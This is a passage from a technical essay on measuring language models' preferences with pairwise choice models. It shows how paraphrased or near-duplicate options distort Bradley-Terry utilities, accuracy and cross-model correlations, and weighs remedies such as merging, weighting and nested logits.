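B's fitted utility is about 0.15 nats higher than A's when the list has one wording of C, but adding a second wording puts A about 0.23 nats ahead, even though none of the original pairwise probabilities changed. The order flips because A does much better than B against C, and the second wording makes that difference count twice. B now ranks second even though it still beats both A and C in direct comparisons.

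More wordings of C make the error larger. With ten wordings, the fit puts A 1.16 nats above B, so it predicts that the model picks A over B 76% of the time, while the true figure is 30%. A Thurstone fit with equal variances also reverses the order of A and B when we add the first paraphrase.

Unlike the red and blue buses, the two wordings of C never take choices from each other. They instead distort the fitted utilities of A and B, which have no duplicates.

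#### The general result

Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if, when an option very similar to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same utility and the utilities of all the other options barely change. The definition applies to data in which the observed shares equal the true probabilities, so collecting more answers won't fix a method that fails it. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with its penalty, isn't robust.

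The proof uses three types of annotator, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of a population. Each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but with its own utilities. Together they prefer A to B 64% of the time, B to C 64% of the time and C to A 55% of the time. A has the highest average win rate at first, but B has the highest after a clone of C is added to the list. The reversal is modest, with A leading by about 0.12 nats before the addition and B by about 0.10 after it. These preferences form a cycle, but the example with three orderings shows that a reversal doesn't require one.

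Procaccia and colleagues also tested a case with real text. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained one reward model on the resulting comparisons and another on a dataset with additional near-duplicates. The original model gave the highest average reward to descriptions that focus on romance, but the model trained with the additional near-duplicates favored those that focus on art. A weighted fit that gives similar options less influence largely prevented this change. The researchers designed the case to demonstrate the problem and caution that it does not show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

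Procaccia and colleagues wrote about populations, but their work may also apply to a single language model. Near-duplicates would be harmless if the model's choices came from one Bradley-Terry scale. However, a model that mixes several orderings behaves like a population, and Chawla and colleagues found evidence of such mixing.

Removing the duplicates doesn't recover the average utility behind such a mixture, either. Suppose a model picks B over A two thirds of the time. B might always lead by 0.69 nats. Or half of the answers might come from a scale on which B leads by 4.6 nats and half from one on which A leads by 0.65, so B leads by 1.98 nats on average. The model chooses B equally often in both cases. Procaccia and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, for any fitting method, the fitted utilities can be arbitrarily far from the average ones in some populations.

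### Effects on the choice of pairs

The remaining effects in this section are deductions from published procedures, not experimental findings.

Mazeika and colleagues ask about only 7% of the pairs on their list, so their design isn't balanced. They begin with a random set of pairs in which each of the 500 options is compared with two others, and fit a Thurstone model to the answers. Next they look for new pairs where the gap between the fitted utilities is in the lowest 10% and the number of comparisons the two options have had so far is in the lowest 20%. They ask about up to 500 of these pairs, refit the model and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they relax the limits and then fill the round with random pairs. They report that this is more accurate than random selection for the same number of questions.

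Two wordings of the same outcome should have similar fitted utilities, so the procedure, which favors pairs with small utility gaps, will tend to compare them. Each round asks 500 questions drawn from roughly 12,000 such pairs. If two paraphrases are always among those pairs, they have about a 4% chance of being compared in a given round and about a 50% chance over 17 rounds. A random pair has a 7% chance overall. The 50% figure is probably too high, because early fits are noisy and will sometimes place the paraphrases far apart.

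A few accidental paraphrases in a list do negligible harm. Suppose instead that a researcher describes 50 outcomes in ten wordings each, which also makes 500 options. Then 2,250 pairs describe the same outcome twice. By the same estimate, the procedure would use about 1,100 of its 8,965 questions on these pairs, compared with about 160 under random selection. Those questions reveal wording effects but almost nothing about how the model ranks the outcomes. They are also the questions where correlated noise is most likely to make a trivial difference look large.

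Duplicates also affect the options near them in value. Suppose the list includes a horse with a utility of 0.2 and ten wordings of the kayak with a utility of 0. All ten horse–kayak pairs have small gaps, so the procedure will favour them over comparisons of the horse with an apartment or an asteroid. Any quirk specific to comparing horses with kayaks, such as a tendency to pick the cheaper of two leisure goods, can then affect the horse's utility through up to ten comparisons. The fitted utilities will also no longer strictly follow average win rates, because different options are compared with different sets of alternatives.

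It is unclear how much of this occurred in practice. Mazeika and colleagues print 20 of their 500 outcomes. None of these is a paraphrase of another, though several share a template, such as receiving a sum of money or spending some hours on a writing task. They also checked that utilities stay similar when the prompts are translated or contain typing errors. Those checks change the whole list at once, so they don't test what happens when two wordings of one outcome are on the same list.

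### Effects on held-out accuracy

Mazeika and colleagues test their fits on randomly drawn pairs that they keep out of the fitting. Random pairs are a sensible choice because the pairs that their procedure selects are unusually close and would make the fit look worse than it is. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar test for rankings of models' values, with 50 Bradley-Terry models each fitted to a random 90% of the comparisons and tested on the remaining 10%.

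Randomly splitting the pairs into training and test data can separate different wordings of the same question. If "apartment or kayak" is in the training data and "apartment or someone gives you a kayak" is in the test data, the test pair is hardly new. Statisticians call this leakage. The test accuracy then partly measures how well the fitted utilities predict rewordings of training questions, when the researcher wants to know how well they predict new comparisons between outcomes.

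Leakage becomes common with only a few wordings per outcome. With two wordings, every comparison between two outcomes has four versions. If the training data cover a random 7.2% of all pairs, the share Mazeika and colleagues use, there is a 20% chance that at least one of the other three versions of a test question is in the training data. With three wordings the chance is 45%, and with ten it is almost certain.

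The model with three orderings shows that extra wordings of an outcome can make the fitted ranking worse while accuracy stays high. With A, B and ten wordings of C, there are 21 pairs, leaving out those that only compare wordings of C. The fit predicts the favourite correctly in the 20 pairs that set A or B against a wording of C, and gets only the comparison of A with B wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 95%, but it is wrong about one of the three comparisons between distinct outcomes. With a single wording of C, the fit gets all three right.

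Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of gaps. In the Rome and Paris example, the fit gives the higher utility to the correct favourite in both pairs that have one, even though it predicts 67% where the model chose that option 52% of the time. A researcher who checks only the direction of choices would miss the distortion.

Near-duplicates can also lower measured accuracy. If the model splits evenly between two paraphrases, a fit can predict its choice only about half the time. With 50 outcomes in ten wordings each, however, paraphrase pairs make up only 1.8% of randomly drawn pairs and would lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

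Researchers who know which options describe the same outcome can avoid the leakage by splitting the data by outcome. If they hold back one comparison between the apartment and the kayak, they should hold back every other wording of it too. They can then weight each pair of outcomes equally when computing accuracy, however many wordings it has.

### Effects on correlations between models

Researchers also compare models by calculating how similar their utilities are. Mazeika and colleagues use the cosine similarity between two models' lists of utilities, which equals the correlation when both lists average zero. Either measure gives every option the same weight, so an outcome with three wordings counts three times.

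Consider four outcomes and two models with the following utilities.

| Outcome | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | +1 |
| Q | +1 | −1 |
| R | −1 | +1 |
| S | −1 | −1 |

The models agree about P and S and disagree about Q and R, so the correlation is 0. If the researcher writes three wordings each of P and S, the correlation rises to +0.5. If the researcher instead writes three wordings each of Q and R, it falls to −0.5. Each model's preferences stay the same in all three cases, and the utilities contain no errors.

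*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* reports that Claude's and Grok's values are negatively correlated. The sign of such a correlation can depend on how many labels the list has for each value. Checking this would require merging overlapping labels and recalculating the correlation.

Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. Repeated outcomes on the list are a less convincing explanation for this trend than for a single correlation, because every model compared the same outcomes. They could still exaggerate the trend if larger models converge mainly on the repeated outcomes.

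Near-duplicates can also make a correlation look more certain than it is. If 500 options describe only 50 outcomes, and the wordings of each outcome have nearly identical utilities, there are only about 50 independent observations. The usual formula for the standard error counts 500, so the standard error should be about three times as large as the formula gives.

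## Finding overlaps and fitting a model that allows for them

Researchers who write three paraphrases of every outcome know which options overlap, but those who collect 500 outcomes from several people, or have a language model write them, usually don't. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs to check. For each pair, researchers can compare the texts, ask whether each text implies the other, or look at how the two options fare in the model's choices.

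### Comparing texts

The quickest way to find overlapping options is to compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts have little in common. A computer can calculate it for every pair in seconds, and the researcher can then read the highest-scoring pairs.

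Paraphrases don't always get the highest similarity scores. Rajput and colleagues checked the embeddings of their 2,500 paraphrases of wrong answers and found that 69 (2.8%) were closer to the right answer than to the wrong answer they reworded. The researchers left those 69 out of their main analysis. Some may have been bad paraphrases.

The opposite error is probably more common in lists of outcomes. Embeddings often place texts close together even though a sensible chooser would value them very differently. For example, "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000" differ only in the number, and a fall in global poverty differs from a rise by one word. Similarity scores are good for finding pairs that might overlap but a poor basis for deciding which of them do.

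### Checking implication in both directions

For each pair on the shortlist, the researcher can ask a language model whether the first text implies the second and whether the second implies the first. If both answers are yes, the texts are paraphrases, and if only one is, the overlap is containment, as when a named candidate's victory implies a victory for their party. Checking every pair in a list of 500 options would take 249,500 questions, so it makes sense to shortlist pairs first.

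A strict reader will miss some paraphrases. "Someone gives you a kayak" implies "You receive a kayak", but "You receive a kayak" may not imply "Someone gives you a kayak", since you could win one in a raffle. Quantities are ambiguous too. Receiving $100 implies receiving $10 if "$10" means "at least $10", but contradicts it if "$10" means "exactly $10".

Two texts can also imply each other and still carry different connotations. "The government raises the inheritance tax" and "The government raises the death tax" describe the same policy, but "death tax" is a term used by the tax's opponents, and a model might choose the second wording less often. The check correctly counts the two texts as one outcome, but the researcher needs the model's choices to tell whether it treats them alike.

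### Comparing choices

To test whether two options are clones, the researcher picks a set K of other options and calculates

$$D_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl(P(i \succ k)-P(j \succ k)\bigr)^2.$$

Perfect clones would have a D of zero if there were no sampling error. With twenty answers per pair and probabilities near 50%, sampling error alone raises their D to about 0.16, so the researcher has to subtract the expected error, as Rajput and colleagues did for Jev.

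In most studies, any two options also share too few comparisons. In Mazeika and colleagues' design, each option is compared with about 36 of the other 499. If the pairs were random, two given options would both be compared with only two or three of the same options. A practical solution is to choose about 30 reference outcomes, spread over the whole utility scale, and compare each suspect wording with all of them. Twenty answers per comparison make 600 answers per wording, enough to measure the difference between two wordings' average win rates with a standard error of at most 3 percentage points.

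Two options can pass this test without being paraphrases. If the Bradley-Terry formula is right, any two outcomes with equal utilities are clones, so a kayak and a bicycle might qualify. A trip to Rome and the same trip plus one euro also come very close, since their shares against Paris differ by only two points. The choices show whether the model values two options equally, but determining whether the options describe the same outcome still requires reading the texts.

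### Perfect and approximate clones in elections

In a related definition from voting theory, two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Each voter then ranks both above or both below any third candidate, so both get the same share of votes against that candidate. One clone can still beat the other every time, as Rome plus a euro would beat Rome.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proposes two measures of how far a pair of candidates is from this ideal. α is the share of voters who rank at least one other candidate between the two, and β is the average number of candidates that voters rank between them. If nine of ten voters rank two candidates next to each other and the tenth ranks them first and last in a field of 100, α is only 0.1 but β is 9.8.

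If a language model mixes several orderings, its answers take the place of the voters. For example, a model might rank three options B, A, C in 60% of its answers, A, C, B in 30% and C, B, A in 10%. A and C are neighbours in 90% of the answers, so their α is 0.1, although A also beats C in 90% of them. A researcher who only has pairwise choices can't see the orderings, but can set a lower limit on α. When an answer ranks two options next to each other, any third option is either above both or below both, so the two options' win rates against it can differ by at most α. Here A beats B in 30% of comparisons and C beats B in 40%, so α is at least 0.1.

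Some voting rules, including instant runoff and ranked pairs, are immune to perfect clones. Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places in each round. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, however close α is to zero, there are elections where removing either approximate clone changes the outcome under both rules. With three candidates and a single winner, removing at least one of the two is always safe under ranked pairs, and under instant runoff if α is at most 1/3. Whether any sensible rule does better with four or more candidates is an open question.

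Clones appear to cause less trouble in real votes. In one of Delemazure's datasets, each person in 2,581 groups of five ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. Of these groups, 36.5% had a pair of perfect clones, compared with the 17.3% expected from random rankings. Removing one of the pair left the outcome unchanged every time under instant runoff and ranked pairs, and 91% of the time under the Borda count. When one of the five people ranked something between the two statements, the outcome stayed the same 85% of the time under instant runoff, 83% under ranked pairs and 71% under the Borda count.

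The Borda figures matter most here because, with a balanced design, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. They suggest that adding a duplicate usually doesn't change which option ranks first, at least on short lists. They don't cover the rest of the ranking or the size of the gaps between options.

A researcher who needs only the order of the options could use the ranked pairs voting rule instead of fitting utilities. In the example with three orderings, ranked pairs puts B first however many wordings of C are on the list. But it doesn't measure the gaps in utility between options, and the result can depend on which voting rule is used. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked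 pairs each put a different candidate first.

### Merging wordings into one outcome

The simplest remedy is to give each outcome one utility and draw its wording at random for each question. If outcome x has $n_x$ wordings and outcome y has $n_y$, the study then estimates

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{n_x n_y}\sum_{i \in x}\sum_{j \in y} P(i \succ j),$$

and the researcher fits the usual formula to these averages. This takes no more questions than a study with one wording per outcome. The same two wordings should appear in both orders, so that wording and order effects don't mix.

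Merging removes the double counting completely. In the three-ordering example, merging the two wordings of C restores the original three probabilities, and B leads A by 0.15 nats. Procaccia and colleagues note that combining the data for identical options is enough to keep exact clones from affecting the standard fit.

They add that no such preparation can make it robust to approximate clones, because whatever similarity threshold the researcher chooses, some options just outside it remain separate. Similarity can also form chains. If the rule merges amounts within 10% of each other, it merges $10 with $11 and $11 with $12, and with a sufficiently dense list it ends up treating $10 and $500,000 as one outcome. Halpern and colleagues also consider exact copies easy to handle and near-duplicates hard.

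Averaging over wordings also shrinks the gaps, as averaging over orders does. For example, if two wordings shift a lead of 2 nats by +1 and −1, the averaged choices imply a lead of only 1.67 nats. Recording which wording each question used is worthwhile because the averages alone can't show whether the wordings led to different choices.

### Estimating a wording effect

With that record, a researcher can split each option's utility into two parts. For wording i of outcome x,

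$$u_i = v_x + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim N(0, \tau^2),$$

where $v_x$ is the value of the outcome and $\delta_i$ is the wording effect. The wording effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and its standard deviation τ measures how much phrasing typically matters. The researcher estimates τ together with the outcome values.

A rough estimate of τ needs only a list with two wordings of each outcome. The squared difference between their fitted utilities is on average $2\tau^2$ plus the squared sampling error of the difference. If the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 0.5 nats and the sampling error is 0.3, then

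$$\tau^2 = \frac{0.5^2 - 0.3^2}{2} = 0.08,$$

and τ is 0.28 nats. In a study that describes each outcome only once, the gap between two outcomes would then carry an uncertainty of 0.4 nats from phrasing alone, however many answers the researcher collects. A lead of 0.3 nats would be weak evidence that the model prefers one outcome to the other. Four wordings per outcome cut the uncertainty to 0.2.

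The precision of the τ estimate depends on the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes in two wordings each, the range within one standard error of the estimate is about 0.23 to 0.32 nats. With five outcomes, an estimate of 0.28 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

This fit should exclude comparisons between two wordings of the same outcome, because correlated noise can make a trivial difference between them look large. Comparing each wording with other outcomes gives a better estimate of the wording effect.

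The model also assumes that the effects of an outcome's different wordings average out. If one person or language model writes every wording in the same flattering tone, the estimate of $v_x$ will include the effect of that tone, and adding more wordings from the same source won't remove it.

This model also does not remove double counting. In the three-ordering example, both wordings of C have a wording effect of zero, so the model reduces to the standard fit and places A 0.23 nats ahead of B, as before. To remove double counting, the researcher must either describe every outcome in the same number of wordings or weight the options.

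### Weighting the options

Procaccia and colleagues keep every option but reduce the influence of those that resemble others. If $w_i$ is the weight of option i, the fitted utilities are the ones that maximize

$$\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, P(i \succ j)\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}} \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i w_i u_i^2,$$

where the second term is a penalty of strength κ on large utilities. The fit needs the observed share for every pair, plus a weight for every option. Its utilities follow the order of the weighted average win rates, $\sum_j w_j P(i \succ j)$, so an opponent with half the weight counts half as much.

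In the three-ordering example, give A and B a weight of 1 and each wording of C a weight of ½. Leaving out comparisons of an outcome with itself, the average win rates are

$$A: \frac{0.30 + \tfrac12(0.90) + \tfrac12(0.90)}{2} = 60\%, \qquad B: \frac{0.70 + \tfrac12(0.60) + \tfrac12(0.60)}{2} = 65\%.$$

These rates match those from the list with one wording of C. Apart from the penalty, the utilities also match, and B again leads A by 0.15 nats. The same weights correct comparisons between models. In the example with two models and four outcomes, if P and S appear in three wordings each, giving each of those wordings a weight of ⅓ returns the correlation from +0.5 to 0.

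#### Weights from geometry

Those weights require someone to identify the paraphrases first. Procaccia and colleagues instead derive weights from the options' positions in a space such as a text embedding space. An option's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other option. This division of the space is called a Voronoi diagram.

Their illustration is a square with sides of length 1 and options at three of its corners. The middle option gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. They then add a near-duplicate of one of the outer options, 0.1 away along the edge.

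| Option | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Outer corner (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| Middle corner (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Outer corner (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near-duplicate (0.9, 1) | not listed | 0.395 |

The near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the option it resembles, and the other two options lose little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting fit is robust to approximate clones if choice probabilities change smoothly with position. Their upper limit on the change in the utilities is proportional to the square root of the distance between the clones, so halving the limit requires clones four times as close.

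A near-duplicate at a distance of 0.1 can still reverse a ranking. In one example, A, B and C are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the near-duplicate is a second wording of C that the model treats exactly like the first. A overtakes B once the wordings of C hold more than 40% of the total weight. Adding the second wording raises their share from 37.5% to 42%, so B's lead of 0.06 nats becomes a lead of 0.05 for A. This shift of 0.10 nats is much smaller than the 0.38 in the unweighted fit, but weights of ½ and ½ on the two wordings would have prevented it.

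The near-duplicate also gets sixteen times the weight of the original. This is harmless if the model treats the two wordings alike, because then only their total weight matters. But suppose A beats the original wording 90% of the time and the new one, which has a more pleasant connotation, 70% of the time. A's win rate against C is then 80% with equal weights but 71% with the geometric weights.

Moving the two closer together makes the split more extreme. At a distance of 0.02 the original keeps a weight of only 0.005, but at exactly zero the rule for ties gives each wording 0.1875. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) criticizes Voronoi weights for these jumps and constructs alternatives in which near-duplicates get nearly equal weights and adding one changes only the weights of options near it.

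Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that some reasonable requirements conflict. If one option is isolated and three others form a tight cluster that counts as a single option, the cluster gets half the weight. If its three options are equally far apart, they get 1/6 each. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. Because the cluster is tiny, a very small movement turns one arrangement into the other and changes the weights abruptly. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement that a cluster's total weight stays fixed.

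Every version requires the researcher to supply a distance between options. Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee of Procaccia and colleagues holds only relative to a chosen embedding, measure of distance and space. These choices affect the utilities even on a list without duplicates, as the first column of the table shows. Connotation is also a problem. If "inheritance tax" and "death tax" are close together in the embedding but the model treats them differently, the model's choices don't change smoothly with position, and the guarantee may not apply.

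#### The "Describe Paris" case study

In the test with descriptions of Paris, 40% of the simulated annotators liked romance best, then art, then food. Another 30% ranked them food, romance, art, and the remaining 30% ranked them art, food, romance. If every annotator strictly followed their ranking, romance would beat art 70% of the time, art would beat food 70% of the time, and food would beat romance 60% of the time.

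One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions focused on food, art or romance. The other also had 1,000, but Procaccia and colleagues added "restaurants" as a fourth focus, so about half the descriptions were about food. Under the strict preferences, adding restaurants lowers the average win rate of romance from 55% to 50% and raises art's from 50% to 57%. This matches the standard reward model's switch from romance to art, which did not occur with the weighted model.

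To get the weights, Procaccia and colleagues reduced each description's embedding to 1,500 numbers, drew 100,000 random points from a cube in that space and counted how many fell closest to each description. There were about 2,000 descriptions, so each got about 50 points on average. They acknowledge that few points in such a cube correspond to any sensible text about Paris. They repeated the test with points nearer to the real descriptions, and romance again came first on both datasets. The method therefore worked with both choices of space, but they tested it on only one question, with duplicates they had planted.

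### Nests and correlated noise

Weights correct for how often an outcome appears on the list, but not for noise that two options share. Shared noise requires a choice model that allows for correlation. The nested logit, which has a parameter λ for each nest, is the easiest of these to fit.

Pairwise choices can be enough to estimate λ. In a nested logit, the log-odds between options from different nests equal the difference in their utilities, while the log-odds between two options in the same nest equal that difference divided by λ. Rome plus a euro leads Rome by 0.08 nats when we compare each with Paris, and by 2.94 nats when we compare them directly. Dividing 0.08 by 2.94 gives a λ of about 0.03. With that λ, and utilities of 0.08 for Rome plus a euro and 0 for both Rome and Paris, the model reproduces all three observed percentages.

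For longer menus, the researcher needs the same options with and without the near-duplicate. A single menu of three gives two independent log-odds, but there are three unknowns: two utility gaps and λ. The second menu supplies the missing information. When a paraphrase joins the menu, the odds of the pair against any outside option should rise by a factor of

$$s^{-\lambda},$$

where s is the original wording's share of the pair's total. At λ = 1 this is Luce's rule, and at λ = 0 the odds stay the same.

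*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* leaves fitting a nested logit to future work, but its average probabilities allow a rough estimate. The paraphrase received 0.124 of the pair's 0.360, a share of 0.344, so s is 0.656. The odds of the pair against the right answer rose from 0.344/0.656 to 0.360/0.640, a factor of 1.073. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 1.073}{-\ln 0.656} = \frac{0.070}{0.422} = 0.17.$$

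This corresponds to a correlation of 0.97 between the noise in the two wordings. The ordinary logit puts the original wording 0.64 nats above its paraphrase, but the nested logit multiplies that gap by λ, which reduces it to 0.11 nats.

This is more an illustration than a measurement, because it uses averages over 547 texts. The study's average log-odds give a different λ. The right answer's log-odds against the pair fell by 0.110 nats and its log-odds against the original wording rose by 0.365, which together imply a λ of 0.110/0.475, or 0.23. A proper estimate would fit the model to individual texts, and λ may well vary among them. A nested logit would also leave some of Jev's behaviour unexplained, because it predicts that adding an unrelated label doesn't change the odds between the other options.

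A probit needs no nests, but a researcher who bases its correlations on text similarity inherits the errors of that measure.

Nests don't remove double counting either. If two wordings of C are in one nest and have equal utilities, a model fitted to pairwise choices still counts every comparison with C twice. A study with both problems needs weights as well as nests.

### Which remedy suits which overlap

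| Overlap | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, when only the outcome matters | Merge them and draw a wording for each question | Hides wording effects and shrinks some gaps |
| Paraphrases, when phrasing matters too | Estimate a wording effect, with equal total weight per outcome | A slant common to all wordings counts as value |
| Accidental near-duplicates in finished data | Divide one outcome's weight among its wordings | Someone has to decide which options belong together |
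| Many near-duplicates that nobody can sort by hand | Weights from an embedding | Results depend on the embedding and the space |
| A shared component, such as a trip plus a euro | Keep both options and put them in a nest | λ is hard to estimate from few comparisons |
| Containment, such as a party and its candidate | Keep both options and never merge them | Their noise may be correlated |
| A series of quantities | Keep every amount and give the series the weight of one outcome | The right total weight is a matter of judgment |
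| Near-duplicates on one long menu | Show one wording per menu, or fit nests | Nests need menus with and without the duplicate |

Before collecting data, the researcher should consider how to weight a series of related options, since seven amounts of money could count as one outcome or as seven. A total weight of one is reasonable if the aim is to compare money with other goods, but equal weights for all options may be better if the study is about the amounts themselves. Fitting the utilities both ways shows whether the choice of weights affects the ranking of the other outcomes.

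A study should deliberately include some paraphrases. Without them, a researcher can't estimate τ, and so can't tell how much of a gap between two outcomes might come from phrasing. Paraphrases also help to separate indifference from an order effect. For both purposes, it is best to plan two or more wordings for a random sample of outcomes, preferably from different writers, and to label each wording with the outcome it describes. The researcher can then leave the extra wordings out of the main fit, or have them share one outcome's weight within it.

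## Testing whether fitted utilities are reliable

A fitting program returns a utility for every option, even if the choices were random or depended mostly on phrasing. Researchers therefore need to change things that shouldn't matter, such as how they describe an outcome or how many wordings of it they list, and check that the utilities stay about the same.

### The evidence for stability

Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triads of outcomes and measured how often a model's choices formed a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce one 25% of the time. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an average accuracy of 94.4% for seven newer models.

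Mazeika and colleagues also changed how they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose, refitted the utilities and calculated the correlation between each pair of versions. They used seven languages, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. They also placed the question after a long extract from a software-engineering task. The correlations were high throughout, and exceeded 0.99 across sampling temperatures. By contrast, according to the literature review in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), questionnaires about models' values give different results when the language, answer format or question order changes.

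Mazeika and colleagues used randomly generated utilities as a baseline. These should have about zero correlation with the real ones, so the baseline is easy to beat. A better comparison would be a second fit to fresh answers to the same prompts, which shows how high the correlation could be if the changes made no difference.

Most of these checks vary the question but not the outcome descriptions. The translations and typing errors do change the descriptions, so they capture some wording effects, but no list includes two wordings of the same outcome.

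A correlation is also unaffected by a change of scale. If a model answered less decisively in Korean and every gap between utilities halved, the correlation with English would still be 1. Small drifts can matter too. Mazeika and colleagues tracked the utilities of seven outcomes in GPT-4o mini while revealing more of a software task over ten steps, and found slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. They call this minimal, but if the slopes are per step, one outcome's utility moved by about 0.6 on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3.

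### Stable tiers, unstable ranks

A ranking can be unreliable between outcomes with similar utilities even when cycle rates are low, predictions are accurate and correlations are high. For example, a model could sort 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, always choose the outcome from the higher tier, and answer at random within a tier. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all come from the same tier. About one in 36 triads meets this condition, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the cycle rate is about 0.7%.

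Utilities fitted to this model's choices would predict every choice between tiers and half of the choices within them. Their overall accuracy would be 92%, the same as Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. Even if rewording the outcomes completely reshuffled the order within every tier, the ranks before and after would have a correlation of 0.97. Real models are unlikely to be this neat, but the example shows that both statistics can be high even when the utilities don't reliably rank outcomes of similar value.

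We can make the same point with wording effects. Suppose the values of the outcomes have a standard deviation of σ across the list, and the wording effects have a standard deviation of τ. If we write two wordings of every outcome and fit each set separately, the correlation between the two sets of utilities, ignoring sampling error, is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, this is 1/1.09, or 0.92, which most researchers would consider a good result.

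Now take two outcomes whose values are 0.3 apart, with one wording each. The difference between their fitted utilities is 0.3 plus the difference between two wording effects, which has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2}$, or 0.42. The chance that the less valuable outcome gets the higher utility is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.3}{0.42}\right) = 24\%.$$

Two studies that described the same two outcomes in different words would disagree about their order 36% of the time.

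If the values follow a normal distribution, about 17% of all pairs are at least this close. The two sets of wordings would give opposite orderings for about 13% of all pairs, or about 16,000 of the 124,750 pairs in a list of 500 outcomes. Near the middle of that list, a wording effect of 0.3 moves an outcome by nearly 60 places.

The correlation also depends on which outcomes are on the list. It rises to 0.98 if the list includes asteroid impacts and large fortunes, so that σ is 2, and falls to 0.74 if the outcomes are all of similar value and σ is 0.5. The two outcomes 0.3 apart change places 24% of the time in both cases. A high correlation on a varied list is therefore weak evidence that fitted utilities are reliable on a narrower one, such as a list of lives saved in different countries. Reporting τ, or the share of pairs that change order, is more informative.

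### A stricter test of transitivity

Chawla and colleagues used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as in the stronger of those two comparisons. For example, if it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model always meets this condition, as does any other statistical model with one utility per option and independent noise from the same distribution. In these models, the utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either.

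The seven models tested had 7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks had right answers: choosing which of two US cities has the larger population, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two were resolving Moral Machine dilemmas and choosing the funnier of two jokes. Each set of 50 items forms 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triads. The models received every pair in both orders under four versions of the system prompt, some of which assigned a role, such as a professional comedian.

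After sorting each triad by average win rate, so that i ranks above j and j above k, Chawla and colleagues calculated the average shortfall

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T} \max\bigl(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\,0\bigr),$$

where T is the set of triads and $p_{ij}$ is the share of choices that i wins against j.

Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that predicts the result of each pair from the gap between the two options' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the favourite's share. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared D in the simulations with D in the real data. For nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one.

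Pooling answers from different prompts could cause such a result, so they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The excess remained in all eight for each of the 27 pairings of model and task that they list. It was typically 3 percentage points per triad, but it was 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

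### Several orderings in one model

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the model first draws ordering k with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows Bradley-Terry with the utilities of that ordering:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{ik}-u_{jk})}}\right].$$

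The prior assumptions favour a small number of orderings. Chawla and colleagues summarize each ordering's weight in a single figure, the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and about 2.5 if three orderings have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Task | Median excess shortfall | Models with about one ordering | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 7.8 points | 1 of 7 | 4.9 |
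| Half-lives | 3.6 points | 3 of 7 | 4.5 |
| Jokes | 2.4 points | 2 of 7 | 3.5 |
| City populations | 1.7 points | 3 of 7 | 4.9 |

On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, in which it protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The human answers split into three orderings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma's. In another, with 26%, people protect doctors and executives instead.

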